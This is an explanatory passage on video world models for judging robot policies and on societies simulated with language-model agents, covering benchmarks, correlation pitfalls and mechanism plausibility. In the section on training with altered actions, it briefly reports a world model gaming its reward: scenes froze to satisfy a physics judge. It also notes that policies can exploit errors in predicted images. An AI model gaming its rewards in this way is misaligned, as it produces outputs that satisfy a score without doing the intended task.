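Here $t$ is the share of noise, from 0 to 1, and not a time in the video. A network $v_\theta$ then learns to estimate the direction from the video to the noise by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\big\rVert^2,$$

where the context $c$ contains the first image and the robot's actions. To make a prediction, the model starts from pure noise and moves against the estimated direction in a few dozen small steps, until a clean video remains. Different starting noise can produce a different future.

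Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, ran robot policies inside seven models of this kind. One round goes as follows:

1. The policy receives the current image, the robot's joint positions and an instruction, and returns a short sequence of actions. In one set-up it returns ten, and the robot carries out the first eight in 0.4 seconds.
2. A converter translates these actions into the format that the world model expects.
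3. The world model generates the images that follow.
4. The program gives the last of these images and the new joint positions to the policy, which chooses its next actions.

After the start, the policy sees nothing from the real run, so this is a closed-loop test. Only one of the seven models predicts the joint positions along with the images. For the others, a separate routine calculates the positions from the commands. If a cupboard door blocks the arm, the calculated positions may still change as if the arm had moved.

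### A learned level of detail, within fixed limits

A physics engine keeps a list of objects with masses, positions and friction coefficients, and a user can read or change any of these values. A video world model has no such list, and training determines which features of a scene it tracks. Nobody has to choose the level of detail by hand, although the builder still limits what the model can represent.

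Frame rate limits what these models can show. Several of the models in *WorldFailBench* predict five images a second. A dropped cup falls about 20 centimetres between two of those images, so the model may never show it slipping out of the hand. Image size is another limit. If 256 pixels cover a table one metre wide, each pixel covers 4 millimetres, and compression removes more detail. The compressed video in Tu and colleagues' model has only one time step for every four frames. The robot's own hand also blocks part of the camera's view.

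The action format matters too. In these tests, a single arm takes seven numbers per action and a humanoid takes 26. Tu and colleagues draw the arm's commanded movement as a skeleton on the image. People's hands can be drawn the same way, so their model could learn from 83,000 recordings of people handling objects and about 45,000 of robots. Adding the human recordings made its predicted images considerably more accurate, but a drawn skeleton doesn't show how hard the fingers press.

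A camera image is therefore a coarse state, and it often isn't closed. The robot that always grips with 4.5 newtons holds one box and drops another that is slightly more slippery. The two boxes can look identical until the robot lifts them, so the model can't learn to predict which one will slip, however many images it is trained on. It can only learn how often boxes slipped in its training data.

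### Three physics tests

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, designed 40 small experiments, each with a starting image and a written prompt. Eight video models made four videos of each experiment, 1,280 in all. A program then tracked the objects and measured what they did. In one experiment, two pendulums have lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$ and periods $T_1$ and $T_2$. The error and the score are

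$$e = \left|\frac{(T_1/T_2)^2}{L_1/L_2} - 1\right|, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e/0.2}.$$

A pendulum four times as long as another should have twice the period. If the video shows the two swinging at the same rate, $e$ is 0.75 and the score is 0.21. The average of such scores, scaled to 100, is the video's physics score $P$. A separate AI model gives a consistency score $C$ for whether the objects persist and the experiment stays visible. The final score is $0.15\,C + 0.85\,P$ if $C$ is at least 80, and only $0.15\,C$ otherwise.

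The best model, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100, and the worst scored 18.81. A steady video with entirely wrong physics can still score 15, so these scores aren't the share of physical laws a model obeys. Scores also varied widely between experiments. All eight models scored above 93 on water levels in connected vessels, where the correct outcome involves little motion. In free fall, every video passed the consistency check, but the average score was 26.61. In the experiment where ice containing a stone melts, no model earned any points for physics.

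Animations with correct physics scored 97.53 on average, so the scoring program rarely penalizes correct motion, at least in simple drawings. It ranked pairs of generated videos the same way as a human rater 52 per cent of the time, and human raters agreed with one another 57 per cent of the time, so small differences in score probably mean little.

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, compare two objects within one video, which removes the need to know the scale or the frame rate. For example, two blocks of different mass that start together on identical slopes must arrive together. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are two measured quantities that should be equal, the score is

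$$S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|}.$$

If one block takes twice as long as the other, the score is 0.67. The best of six video generators averaged 0.419 over eight kinds of motion, although all six scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. One model reached 0.85 on the sliding blocks, but none exceeded 0.08 on collisions. The collision score is the share of scenes that get the order of two distances right. Random guessing would get about half right, so most of these videos probably failed in a more basic way, such as a block that never moved.

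In both model families that Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested in two sizes, the larger version had the higher average score for physical consistency (0.20 against 0.15 and 0.42 against 0.21), though it did worse on some kinds of motion. These averages don't quite support their conclusion that larger networks are no more physically consistent than smaller ones.

In the third test, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026, *Physion-Eval*) gave five models the first frame and a caption from each of 2,486 real videos. Two trained human annotators looked for physical errors in each generated video, and a third settled disagreements. They found at least one error in 83.3 per cent of third-person videos and 93.5 per cent of first-person videos, whose view is closest to that of a robot's head camera. The source videos were chosen because they show a clear physical process, so the rates for ordinary scenes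 may be lower.

In a separate experiment, untrained viewers saw a mix of real clips and generated clips with known errors. They judged the real clips realistic more often than the generated ones, by 25 to 37 percentage points for third-person clips and 48 to 62 points for first-person clips. Many of the errors are therefore easy to miss, at least in third-person clips.

*Physion-Eval* offers a likely explanation for the errors. The training objective rewards videos that look right but includes no physical laws, and internet videos contain few clean examples of objects interacting.

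### When a wrong image matters

All three tests gave the models text and images but no robot commands, so they provide little evidence about whether a model responds correctly to an action. A visual error affects control only if it changes what the policy does next or whether the task counts as done. A flickering shadow on the wall usually changes neither, while a cup that vanishes from the robot's hand changes both. If objects fall too slowly in a model, the error is serious for a robot that catches balls but hardly matters for one that wipes tables.

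A physically possible video can also be useless for control. At one stage, Tu and colleagues rewarded their model only for physical plausibility, and it tended to produce nearly motionless scenes. These scenes broke no laws of physics, but the robot in them didn't carry out its commands.

A more direct test is to run several policies in the model and compare their results with those on the real robot.

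### Judging policies inside a world model

Suppose there are $K$ policies. Policy $i$ succeeds at a rate $s_i$ on the real robot and $\hat{s}_i$ in the world model. Researchers commonly report three measures. The *Pearson correlation* is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \mu_s)(\hat{s}_i - \mu_{\hat{s}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \mu_s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{s}_i - \mu_{\hat{s}})^2}},$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\mu_{\hat{s}}$ are the averages over the policies. It equals 1 if the predicted rates lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the real ones. The *absolute error* is the average of $|\hat{s}_i - s_i|$. The *mean maximum rank violation* measures how costly mistakes in the ranking are:

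$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \max_{j} v_{ij},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the real difference $|s_i - s_j|$ if the model ranks the two policies wrongly and 0 if it ranks them correctly. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore costs little.

A model can score well on some of these measures and badly on others. If three policies succeed 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time in reality and 60, 75 and 90 per cent of the time in the model, the correlation is a perfect 1 and the rank violation is 0, but the average absolute error is 25 percentage points. An engineer could use this model to choose the best policy, but not to decide whether that policy is reliable enough to use.

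Tu and colleagues report that their model, HF-WM, did very well on all three measures. They took six general-purpose robot policies from a public leaderboard, each with 90 real sessions. HF-WM generated a video of every session, and GPT-5 judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded. The success rates from the videos had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones, an absolute error of 2.41 percentage points and a rank violation of 0.002. The only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success.

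The comparison used real robots, which makes it stronger than a test against another simulator. But the test was open-loop. HF-WM received the first image and the actions the policy had taken in the real session, so the policy never had to react to a generated image. The actions may also reveal the outcome, since a robot that has dropped a cup may reach for it again instead of carrying on to the shelf.

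The small absolute error hints at this. If each session had an independent 50% chance of success, the success rates of two sets of 90 real sessions would differ by about 6 percentage points on average. HF-WM's error was smaller, perhaps because the starting scenes or the recorded actions largely determine the outcome. Obtaining those actions required running the policy on a real robot first, so the result shows that HF-WM can often reconstruct what happened, which is easier than predicting what an untested policy will do.

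A world model can also get the overall success rate exactly right while getting individual sessions wrong, for example by simulating five failed sessions as successes and five successful ones as failures.

### What happens when the policy reacts to generated images

*WorldFailBench* ran closed-loop tests, and the results were much worse. Most of the tests compare the world models with RoboTwin, a conventional simulator in which a two-armed robot does 20 tasks. Five policies attempted each task 50 times. As a baseline, the researchers ran the same policies in RoboTwin a second time. The table shows how well each model matched the differences between policies, first in success rate and then in the stage of the task at which they failed.

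| Evaluator | Correlation for success rates | Correlation for failure stages |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, second run | 0.942 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 |

Even DW05, the best model for predicting success rates, barely helped identify where different policies fail. In a task of sorting blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66 per cent of RoboTwin runs and failed to place a block in 16 per cent. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6 and 46 per cent, so an engineer who relied on it would work on placing when the main problem was grasping.

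These correlations aren't directly comparable with HF-WM's 0.983. HF-WM wasn't among the seven models, and the correlations are averages over separate tasks. Three of the five policies are also versions of one policy trained on different amounts of data, so the differences between policies may be smaller. But the second run of RoboTwin shows that they were large enough to measure.

The researchers also looked for small changes to a scene that make a policy much less reliable. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success in RoboTwin from 100 per cent to zero. Four of the seven models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, the models understated the size of the change in 95.2 per cent of comparisons.

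This can make a difficult scene look too easy, but the models can also be too pessimistic. In LIBERO, another simulator, turning a book by 10 degrees reduced a policy's success from 100 to 70 per cent, but three models predicted zero for both positions. In DreamDojo's predictions for another task, the robot failed to grasp a soup tin in nearly every run, whereas in LIBERO it failed to do so in 18 to 36 per cent of runs, depending on the policy. The models all respond too weakly to the change in the scene.

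Only the tests on the G1, a humanoid, used a real robot. It swept up rubbish and collected clothes, with four versions of the policy for each task. A2World was the best of six models at matching how the versions differed in their types of failure when sweeping, with a correlation of 0.51, but its correlation for clothes was −0.21. *WorldFailBench* presents this as evidence that accuracy on one task doesn't carry over to another. The evidence is suggestive but thin, with only four policies per task. Measured by the error in how often each kind of failure occurs, A2World was best at sweeping and third for clothes, only slightly behind the leader.

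### Why a correlation over a few policies can mislead

Chance can produce a high correlation when there are few policies. If a model's predictions are random draws from a normal distribution, the correlation exceeds 0.9 about 14 per cent of the time with three policies, 5 per cent with four and 0.7 per cent with six. HF-WM's correlation of 0.983 over six policies is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the usual formula gives it a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.85 to 0.998.

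A single policy with an unusually high success rate can also make the correlation high. Suppose five policies succeed 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent of the time and a sixth succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If the model predicts the sixth rate exactly but predicts the other five rates in reverse order, the correlation is still 0.88. An engineer who uses this model to choose among the five weaker policies will pick the worst one. The test has mainly shown that the model can tell a very good policy from a poor one.

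Developers usually have to compare policies that are much closer in quality, such as this week's version and last week's. A more useful test would run many policies of similar quality in a closed loop and report absolute error as well as correlation.

### Why world models imagine success

Most recordings of robots show successful demonstrations, since people collect them to teach robots a task. When the image doesn't determine the outcome, a model's average prediction depends on who produced the data, as with the blocked corridor. Suppose half of the boxes a robot will meet are the slippery kind, which it will drop because it presses with only 4.5 newtons. The model learned from skilled operators who pressed harder when necessary and whose failed attempts were mostly deleted, so the box stays in the hand in 95 per cent of its recordings. If the recordings give the command only as "close the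 gripper", without the force, the model will predict success 95 per cent of the time, although the robot will succeed only half the time.

The written prompt can add to this bias. Tu and colleagues found that a model may follow the meaning of the prompt instead of the robot's actions. If the prompt describes a robot picking up a cup, the model could show the robot doing so even when the commanded actions close its hand beside the cup. The team therefore used the same neutral sentence as the prompt for every robot recording.

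To measure the bias, they compared 100 successful recordings from an existing collection of demonstrations with 100 failed attempts by real robots. They gave each model the recorded actions, then had another network estimate the robot's actions from the generated video. For OSCAR, an earlier model, the error in these actions was 0.445 on the successful recordings and 0.712 on the failed ones. For Cosmos 3, the model HF-WM builds on, the two errors were almost equal, at 1.101 and 1.114. By this measure, then, the bias isn't equally strong in all models. Some of the difference between successful and failed recordings could also be due to the scenes, since the two sets came from different sources.

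### Training on altered actions

Recordings of failures to train on are scarce, so Tu and colleagues alter the actions in successful recordings. They might keep the gripper open when it should close, or shift the hand to one side. No video exists of what would have happened next, so the model can't learn by copying one. The model generates four videos for the same altered actions, and two automatic judges score them. One checks whether the robot moves as commanded. The other, a general AI model, answers eight yes-or-no questions about the physics, such as whether an object floats without support.

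Training then makes the better videos in each group more likely. If video $k$ has reward $r_k$, and the four rewards have mean $\mu_r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, its weight in training is roughly

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give weights of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. In one example, a cup hung in the air after the gripper opened, but after the extra training it fell.

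On failed attempts, this training reduced the error in the robot's actions from 0.376 to 0.336. The same procedure without altered actions gave an error of 0.374, so nearly all the improvement came from altering the actions. Both judges were necessary because the model exploited either reward when trained on it alone. With only the judge of movement, the robot followed its commands but objects behaved implausibly, and with only the judge of physics, the scenes tended to freeze.

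The method teaches a model that a released cup must fall, but not whether a weak grip will hold. A weakly gripped box could slip or stay put, and the judge's instructions allow a video of either outcome if the contact between gripper and object looks right. The judge can reject impossible outcomes but has no information about how often the possible ones occur, because that depends on friction and force, which the images don't show.

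The judges can also miss errors. In *Physion-Eval*, Gemini 3.0 Pro failed to flag about 74 per cent of third-person videos and 90 per cent of first-person videos that contained clear physical errors. HF-WM's training used a newer Gemini model and more specific questions, so its judge may have missed fewer. The altered actions are also limited to those the researchers thought of, and a new policy may fail in other ways.

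### Choosing actions and learning from real ones

A robot can also use a world model while it works. In another test by Tu and colleagues, a policy proposed four action sequences at each decision. HF-WM predicted a short video for each, another network scored the videos, and the robot carried out the sequence with the highest score. Over 90 tasks, the success rate rose from 27.8 to 30.0 per cent. The test ran entirely in the LIBERO simulator, so it doesn't show that the method would help a real robot.

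Such a small gain could have several causes. HF-WM may have predicted the wrong outcome, the scoring network may have preferred a worse video even though all four were accurate, or none of the four sequences may have been good. Better video prediction helps only in the first case. In a simulator, researchers can tell these causes apart by returning to the same state and carrying out all four sequences. If one succeeds but the robot chose another, comparing the predicted videos with the actual results shows whether the prediction or the scoring was at fault.

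More data from real robots would address prediction errors that altered actions can't. Recordings of a policy handling real boxes show how often it drops the kinds of boxes it encounters. The team whose model predicted that a box would jump into a humanoid's hand corrected the error by adding data from real robots.

Engineers can also train the policy directly on the real robot, without a world model. The policy then has no predicted images whose errors it could exploit. But every attempt takes up the robot, and somebody has to put the objects back. *WorldFailBench* used 5,000 runs in RoboTwin as its reference to measure five policies that were already trained. At one minute per run, including the reset, the same number of runs would take a real robot about 83 hours. Even after training on the real robot, a policy that has practised only on boxes that are easy to grip can drop a slippery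 one.

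## What can a simulated society explain?

Engineers judge a robot simulator by how well policies trained in it work on a real machine. Social scientists often build simulators to learn why a pattern arises, such as a city dividing into separate districts or a product selling slowly for years and then suddenly catching on. A simulator can reproduce such a pattern accurately through a different mechanism from the one that causes it in reality.

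### Schelling's households

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published an agent-based model of residential segregation that is simple enough to run with coins on a chessboard. One version goes as follows:

1. Place households from two groups, blue and green, at random on a grid, and leave some squares empty.
2. For each household, look at the occupied squares among the eight around it and work out what share of these neighbours belongs to its own group.
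3. If the share is below 30 per cent, move the household to an empty square where it is at least 30 per cent.
4. Repeat until no household wants to move.

These preferences are mild, since a household is content even if 70 per cent of its neighbours belong to the other group. But each move can cause others. Suppose a blue household has six neighbours, two blue and four green. Its neighbours are 33 per cent blue, so it stays. If one of the blue neighbours leaves, the share drops to one in five, or 20 per cent, and the household leaves too. Suppose it then moves next to a green household that had two green neighbours out of six. The green household now has two out of seven, or 29 per cent, so it also moves.

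In a typical run with two groups of equal size, the average household's share of neighbours from its own group rises from about half to roughly 70 per cent. Large areas become almost entirely blue or green, although no household required that. The model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce strong separation, so a segregated map is weak evidence that people want to live apart.

Schelling's model doesn't show that any real city became segregated through the chain reaction it describes. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of US census data that found something similar. White population growth fell sharply in neighbourhoods where the minority share was just above a threshold, which differed from city to city. But as Liu and colleagues point out, a neighbourhood's changing population doesn't reveal why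 households left. Some may have disliked their new neighbours, while others may have expected everyone else to leave.

### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Joshua Epstein, a leading advocate of agent-based modelling, made this method a standard for explanation. He holds that nobody has explained a social pattern until they can "grow" it, or produce it from individuals who follow local rules. A model that does this has *generative sufficiency*.

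Growing a pattern in a simulation may not be enough to explain it, even if explaining it requires growing it. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) note in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* that a successful simulation demonstrates a sufficient cause but not a necessary one. They quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way.

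### One curve, two causes

The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass introduced in 1969, describes how a new product spreads. If $F$ is the share of the population that has already adopted it, the share that adopts in the next period is

$$(p + qF)(1 - F).$$

Here $p$ is the influence of advertising and other outside sources, $q$ is the strength of imitation, and $1-F$ is the share that hasn't adopted yet. With $p = 0.03$, $q = 0.38$ and $F = 0.2$, the result is (0.03 + 0.076) × 0.8, so about 8.5 per cent of the population adopts next. Sales start slowly, speed up as more people see others using the product, and slow down when few non-adopters remain.

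Now suppose that nobody imitates anyone. The product costs £1,000 at launch and its price falls by £50 a year. Each household buys it once the price reaches the most it is willing to pay. These thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of £640 and a standard deviation of £175.

| Year | Adopted so far, imitation | Adopted so far, price thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 4% |
| 4 | 19% | 18% |
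| 7 | 48% | 48% |
| 10 | 78% | 79% |
| 13 | 94% | 95% |

From the first year on, the two curves differ by at most about one percentage point. Ordinary sales figures are too noisy to tell them apart, and a modeller free to choose the thresholds could match any rising curve exactly.

The two models predict different results as soon as someone intervenes. If the manufacturer freezes the price at £800 after the fourth year, sales continue as before in the imitation model but stop in the threshold model, with adoption at 18 per cent of the population. If the manufacturer instead gives the product to another 10 per cent of the population, chosen at random from those who don't have it, each remaining person's chance of adopting in the following year rises from 10 to 14 per cent in the imitation model but stays at 10 per cent in the threshold model.

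More detailed data would help. A survey might show whether people buy soon after their friends do. Even this could mislead, because friends often have similar incomes and would reach their price thresholds at about the same time.

An agent-based version of the Bass model can use such data. Under its rule, as given in *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025), a person adopts in each step with probability $p$ because of outside influence, or with probability $q$ times the share of their contacts who have adopted. With the values above, someone with no adopters among four contacts has a 3 per cent chance of adopting, and someone with two has a chance of about 21 per cent. The overall share $F$ is then not enough to predict the next step, because who knows whom also matters.

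### Building a society from language models

In these models, the programmer writes the rule that each person follows. In a society of language-model agents, a model reads a description of a situation and decides what a person would do. Each agent usually has several parts:

- The *persona* is a text that describes the agent, such as a cautious farmer of 60 who distrusts advertising. The program includes it in every request to the language model.
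- A *memory* stores what has happened to the agent. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the program has to find the relevant records and include them too.
- In *reflection*, the model draws general conclusions from these records, such as "my neighbour exaggerates", and the program stores them as new memories.
- In *planning*, the model writes down what the agent intends to do, and revises it when something unexpected happens.

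A simulation also needs a way to decide what happens when agents act. If two agents try to buy the last loaf, an ordinary program can apply a fixed rule, or another language model can act as a "game master" and describe the outcome. *ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) credits *Generative Agents*, the system behind the simulated town of Smallville, with introducing memory, reflection and planning. It credits a later system, Concordia, with providing reusable game masters.

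The modeller still fixes much of the simulation, including the agents, who can talk to whom, the order of turns and the available actions. Liu and colleagues simulated a residential block in mid-century America with 32 homes, 30 per cent of them occupied by Black households at the start. In each of a run's twenty half-year periods, every household chooses one of eleven main actions, such as talking to a neighbour, looking at housing options or moving. New families move into vacated homes in pairs, one white and one Black.

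Such settings can determine whether a pattern appears. When the instructions let households choose any number of actions, they spent their time on conversation and routine, and some decided to move in only one of six test runs. When they had to choose exactly one action, some decided to move in every run. Reading the records also showed that the program had failed to carry out some decisions to move.

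### Open-ended behaviour

The main attraction of simulating people with language models is that the agents can do things nobody wrote a rule for. Households simulated with language models could come up with a tenants' union in conversation, argue about the dues and choose a leader, even if the simulation's builder never defined unions.

In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) want modellers to go much further in this direction. They complain that most simulations still use predefined tasks, closed environments and narrow measures of success. Because real societies change their own rules, Chen and colleagues want simulated agents and environments to change together, and they welcome unpredictability, including new norms and institutions that the modellers didn't plan.

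Open conversation doesn't help much if the rest of the simulation is fixed. If the menu has no action for withholding rent, the tenants' union can talk about a rent strike but never hold one. Unpredictability also makes a simulation harder to check. An unexpected institution might be a discovery about societies or the result of a phrase in the prompt. Chen and colleagues present a position and a research programme, but no experiment that distinguishes these possibilities.

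### Too human to model?

Zeng and colleagues argue the opposite with a thought experiment. They imagine rebuilding the agent-based Bass model with 100 language-model agents, including Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, who is cautious and set in his ways. They didn't run this model, but describe the problems its builder would face.

A step in the Bass model often stands for a year, while a conversation takes minutes. Either one conversation has to represent a year of changing opinions, or the agents must hold an enormous number of conversations, most of them irrelevant. If Novy and Stony talk only once a year, the builder has to make sure they discuss the product and not, say, the weather. But a prompt that steers them more firmly towards the product leaves less of the decision to them.

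The builder could also tell each agent to adopt once a certain number of its friends have adopted. The conversations would then be unnecessary, because one line of code could apply the same rule.

Stony must stay in character but change his mind believably over many years. A language model might make him too rigid or too easily led. For example, he might adopt the product because Novy reminds him of a demonstration that never took place.

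Finally, the builder runs the model and gets a curve and a huge number of conversations. If the curve is too steep, there is no parameter $p$ or $q$ to adjust. The builder can only rewrite the prompts, personas or memory system and try again. Zeng and colleagues conclude that such agents are too detailed to serve as an abstraction and too artificial to serve as an explanation. They would rather use the agents where language matters, as in mock trials or training for difficult conversations.

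The journal version of *Too human to model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2026) attributes the problems to using a detailed tool to find out how individual behaviour produces large-scale patterns, rather than to inherent faults in language models. It still rates language models as weak for explanation, and it lowers their rating for helping groups reach a shared understanding from "strong" to "mixed", because that use depends on trust.

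### Can a sentence replace a parameter?

Liu and colleagues offer a partial answer to the complaint that there is nothing to adjust. They add one sentence to every agent's profile, leave everything else the same, and compare the result with a run without it. In the segregation study they did this for eight sentences, each in twelve set-ups with different language models and wordings. The table shows the average share of households that left per period:

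| Idea behind the added sentence | White households | Black households | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 3.4% | 2.4 |
| Dislike of being outnumbered | 11.2% | 5.2% | 6.0 |
| Prejudice against other groups | 12.7% | 5.9% | 6.8 |
| Wanting neighbours of one's own group | 8.7% | 3.8% | 4.9 |
| Expecting similar neighbours to leave | 10.4% | 5.9% | 4.5 |
| Wanting children to grow up among different people | 3.8% | 3.1% | 0.7 |

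A single sentence can therefore change how a whole simulated block behaves, in a direction the modeller predicted. Across this study and three others, 12 of 23 sentences had an effect whose 90 per cent interval lay entirely on the predicted side.

The table also illustrates the objection to Epstein's standard. Four different motives widened the difference, so we can't tell from a wide difference which motive is at work. The timing of departures is a better clue. When households expected others to leave, departures came in period 7.1 on average, compared with 10.6 without an added sentence.

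White households left more often than Black ones even with no sentence added. No rule required this, so the difference presumably comes from what the language models had learned about American cities. If so, the simulation contains a cause that the modeller didn't put there and can't easily remove.

A sentence is also less precise than a number. Doubling $q$ doubles the strength of imitation, but no change of wording reliably does the same. In a game where players could contribute to a shared fund, Liu and colleagues tried 26 wordings of the idea that people dislike ending up with less than others. Half of them shifted the contribution rate in the opposite direction to the one predicted. A different sentence, about matching other people's contributions, lost about two-thirds of its effect when they moved it from the end of the profile to near the beginning.

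A simulation can also produce a predicted result for the wrong reason. In another game, sixteen players sat at four tables, contributed to a fund at each table and then changed tables. Players contributed 1.76 credits more on average when their profile said that they tend to copy the people around them, as we would expect if cooperation spread from person to person. But most of the increase can't have come from copying, because in the first round, before anyone had seen what others did, they already contributed 7.3 credits with the sentence and 5.7 without it. The sentence may have made players more generous from the start, and only an experiment that hides other players' contributions could show whether copying added anything.

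### How plausible is the mechanism?

Zhao and colleagues propose a scale that separates whether a simulation produces a pattern from whether it does so for plausible reasons. Their running example is a simulated social network whose users become polarised:

| Level | What the modeller provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Agents post and reply while researchers watch |
| 1 | A measurable target | The sentiment of posts splits into clusters |
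| 2 | A hypothesis that matches parts of the simulation to real causes | Users respond to views like their own, and the feed promotes posts that get responses |
| 3 | Evidence for that hypothesis | Opinions come from a survey, the feed copies a documented one, and weakening its promotion reduces polarisation |

A level-0 simulation may be enough for a demonstration, so a higher level isn't always better. But each level adds a claim that someone could prove wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe a final level, at which a simulation fully matches the real mechanism, and say nobody can reach it.

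By this scale, much published work supports weaker claims than it seems to. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which 22 of 35 studies relied mainly on *believability*, meaning that people or language models judged whether the behaviour seemed realistic. They add that researchers often show that an agent works, for example that it remembers facts, and treat this as evidence for claims about the whole society. Even a perfectly believable conversation between Novy and Stony would be no evidence of whether imitation or falling prices produced the adoption curve.

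The scale doesn't show which rival explanation is right. Both models of the product can reach level 2 with a clear hypothesis. Sales records showing that prices fell might raise the threshold model to level 3, although prices can also fall while people buy the product because their friends did. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that level 3 needs finer distinctions between strong and weak evidence.

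### Putting real data into the simulation

He and colleagues try to make simulated societies more realistic by taking the people, places and social ties from real data. In one test, they simulated the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026, using personas from census data for 60 agents in each of 73 constituencies. Compared with shuffling the personas at random among the constituencies, placing them in their matching constituencies reduced the average error in party shares from 16.9 to 9.05 percentage points, with improvements in 68 constituencies. The election took place after the stated end of both language models' training data, so the models could not have memorized the result.

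In another test, 768 agents spread news of the discovery of the Higgs boson. A combined measure of error was 28 per cent lower when the links between agents were copied from a real network than when the same number of links were placed at random. A third test simulated traffic during a storm at 24 sites in Finland. Local road and weather data reduced the error in traffic flow from 37 to 33 percentage points. The error in speed also fell, but the confidence interval for that reduction included zero.

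These results show that it matters who lives where and who is connected to whom, but the baselines are easy to beat. Shuffling the personas removes nearly all the real differences between constituencies, so almost any correct local information should help. He and colleagues don't compare the election simulation with opinion polls or the previous election's results, either of which might have been more accurate.

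Real data also don't ensure that the mechanism is right. Even on a real social network with real incomes, the two models of the product would predict different effects from a price freeze.

### Exploring, explaining and forecasting

*Exploring* means finding out what could happen. The modeller has to check that the program works as intended and try a range of settings, but the results don't have to match any real society. Zhao and colleagues describe a project in which researchers spent a year designing simulations with a university's emergency-preparedness team. The team doubted the simulations' predictions, however believable the agents were. But a simulated evacuation that was clearly wrong reminded them of things they knew and hadn't written down, such as the need for wheelchair ramps.

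Schelling's model is also a good exploration, because it revealed a possibility few people would have guessed. Modellers go wrong when they present an exploration as advice. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, and suggested that the lessons might help national leaders. Zhao and colleagues cite critics who found that more than 16,000 articles on the game had explained very little about real societies. Another critic they cite, Eckhart Arnold, observes that modellers tend to retreat to the claim that they were only exploring when they are challenged.

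To explain a pattern, a simulation must reproduce it, and there must also be evidence about its cause. For Schelling's model, a researcher could ask families what mix of neighbours they would accept, then check whether the model produces the separation seen in their city when it uses those answers. The researcher would also have to test rival causes, such as differences in income or landlords who refuse certain tenants. An intervention that affects only one proposed cause, such as the price freeze, would give stronger evidence.

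*Forecasting* requires a record of correct predictions about events the modeller hadn't seen, and a comparison with simpler methods. It doesn't always require the right mechanism. A barometer helps predict a storm without causing it, and either model of the product would forecast next year's sales well as long as nobody interfered.

That condition is easy to break, because people often ask for a forecast in order to decide whether to interfere. A government that wants to know what a subsidy would do can't rely on a model's good record from years without one. It could try the subsidy in a few towns first and compare the results with each model's predictions. If it can't run such a trial, it needs separate evidence that people respond to prices as the model assumes.

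## Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

Many users of simulated people want a practical substitute for real ones rather than an explanation. A company may want to know how its customers would answer a survey, or an AI developer may need people to test a new assistant on. Both can ask a language model to play those people, which is faster and cheaper than recruiting real ones. Whether this works depends on what the model has to match: one person's answers, the spread of answers in a group, or what a group does when its members interact. A simulation that matches the first two can still get the third wrong.

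Suppose ten nurses answer a private survey about a new rota, with six in favour and four against. A simulated copy of each nurse gives the same answer as the original. The nurses and the copies then discuss the rota in separate groups and vote openly. A real nurse changes her mind only if at least eight of her nine colleagues disagree with her, while a simulated one changes hers if more than half do. Each opponent of the rota faces six colleagues who disagree, so the real nurses vote six to four again and the simulated ones vote ten to nil. The survey didn't measure how anyone responds to disagreement, so matching every answer on it doesn't show that the copies will vote as the nurses do.

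A simulation can also fail the first test and pass the others. If someone shuffled the names on the ten surveys, many copies would give the wrong person's answer, but the split between answers would stay the same. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) give the example of simulated birds that follow three simple rules and still form complex flocks.

### One person's answers

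In this field, a *digital twin* is a language model given detailed information about one person so that it can answer questions as that person would. Park and co-authors (2024) made twins of over 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the twins had a relative accuracy of 85 per cent. This is the twins' accuracy divided by people's own consistency when asked again. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, for example, the twins got 68 per cent right.

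Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, object that the data behind this result aren't public, and that nobody can tell how much the interviews had already covered the survey's questions. A later public dataset, Twin-2K-500, holds the answers of over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions. The simulated people built from it reached a relative accuracy of 88 per cent on questions held back for testing, but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the real people.

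Peng and colleagues invited the people in this dataset back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to share an article or apply for a job. In all, 1,784 of them took part. Each twin's prompt contained about 128,000 characters of that person's earlier answers. If person $i$ answers $h_i$ and the twin answers $t_i$, the accuracy for one outcome is

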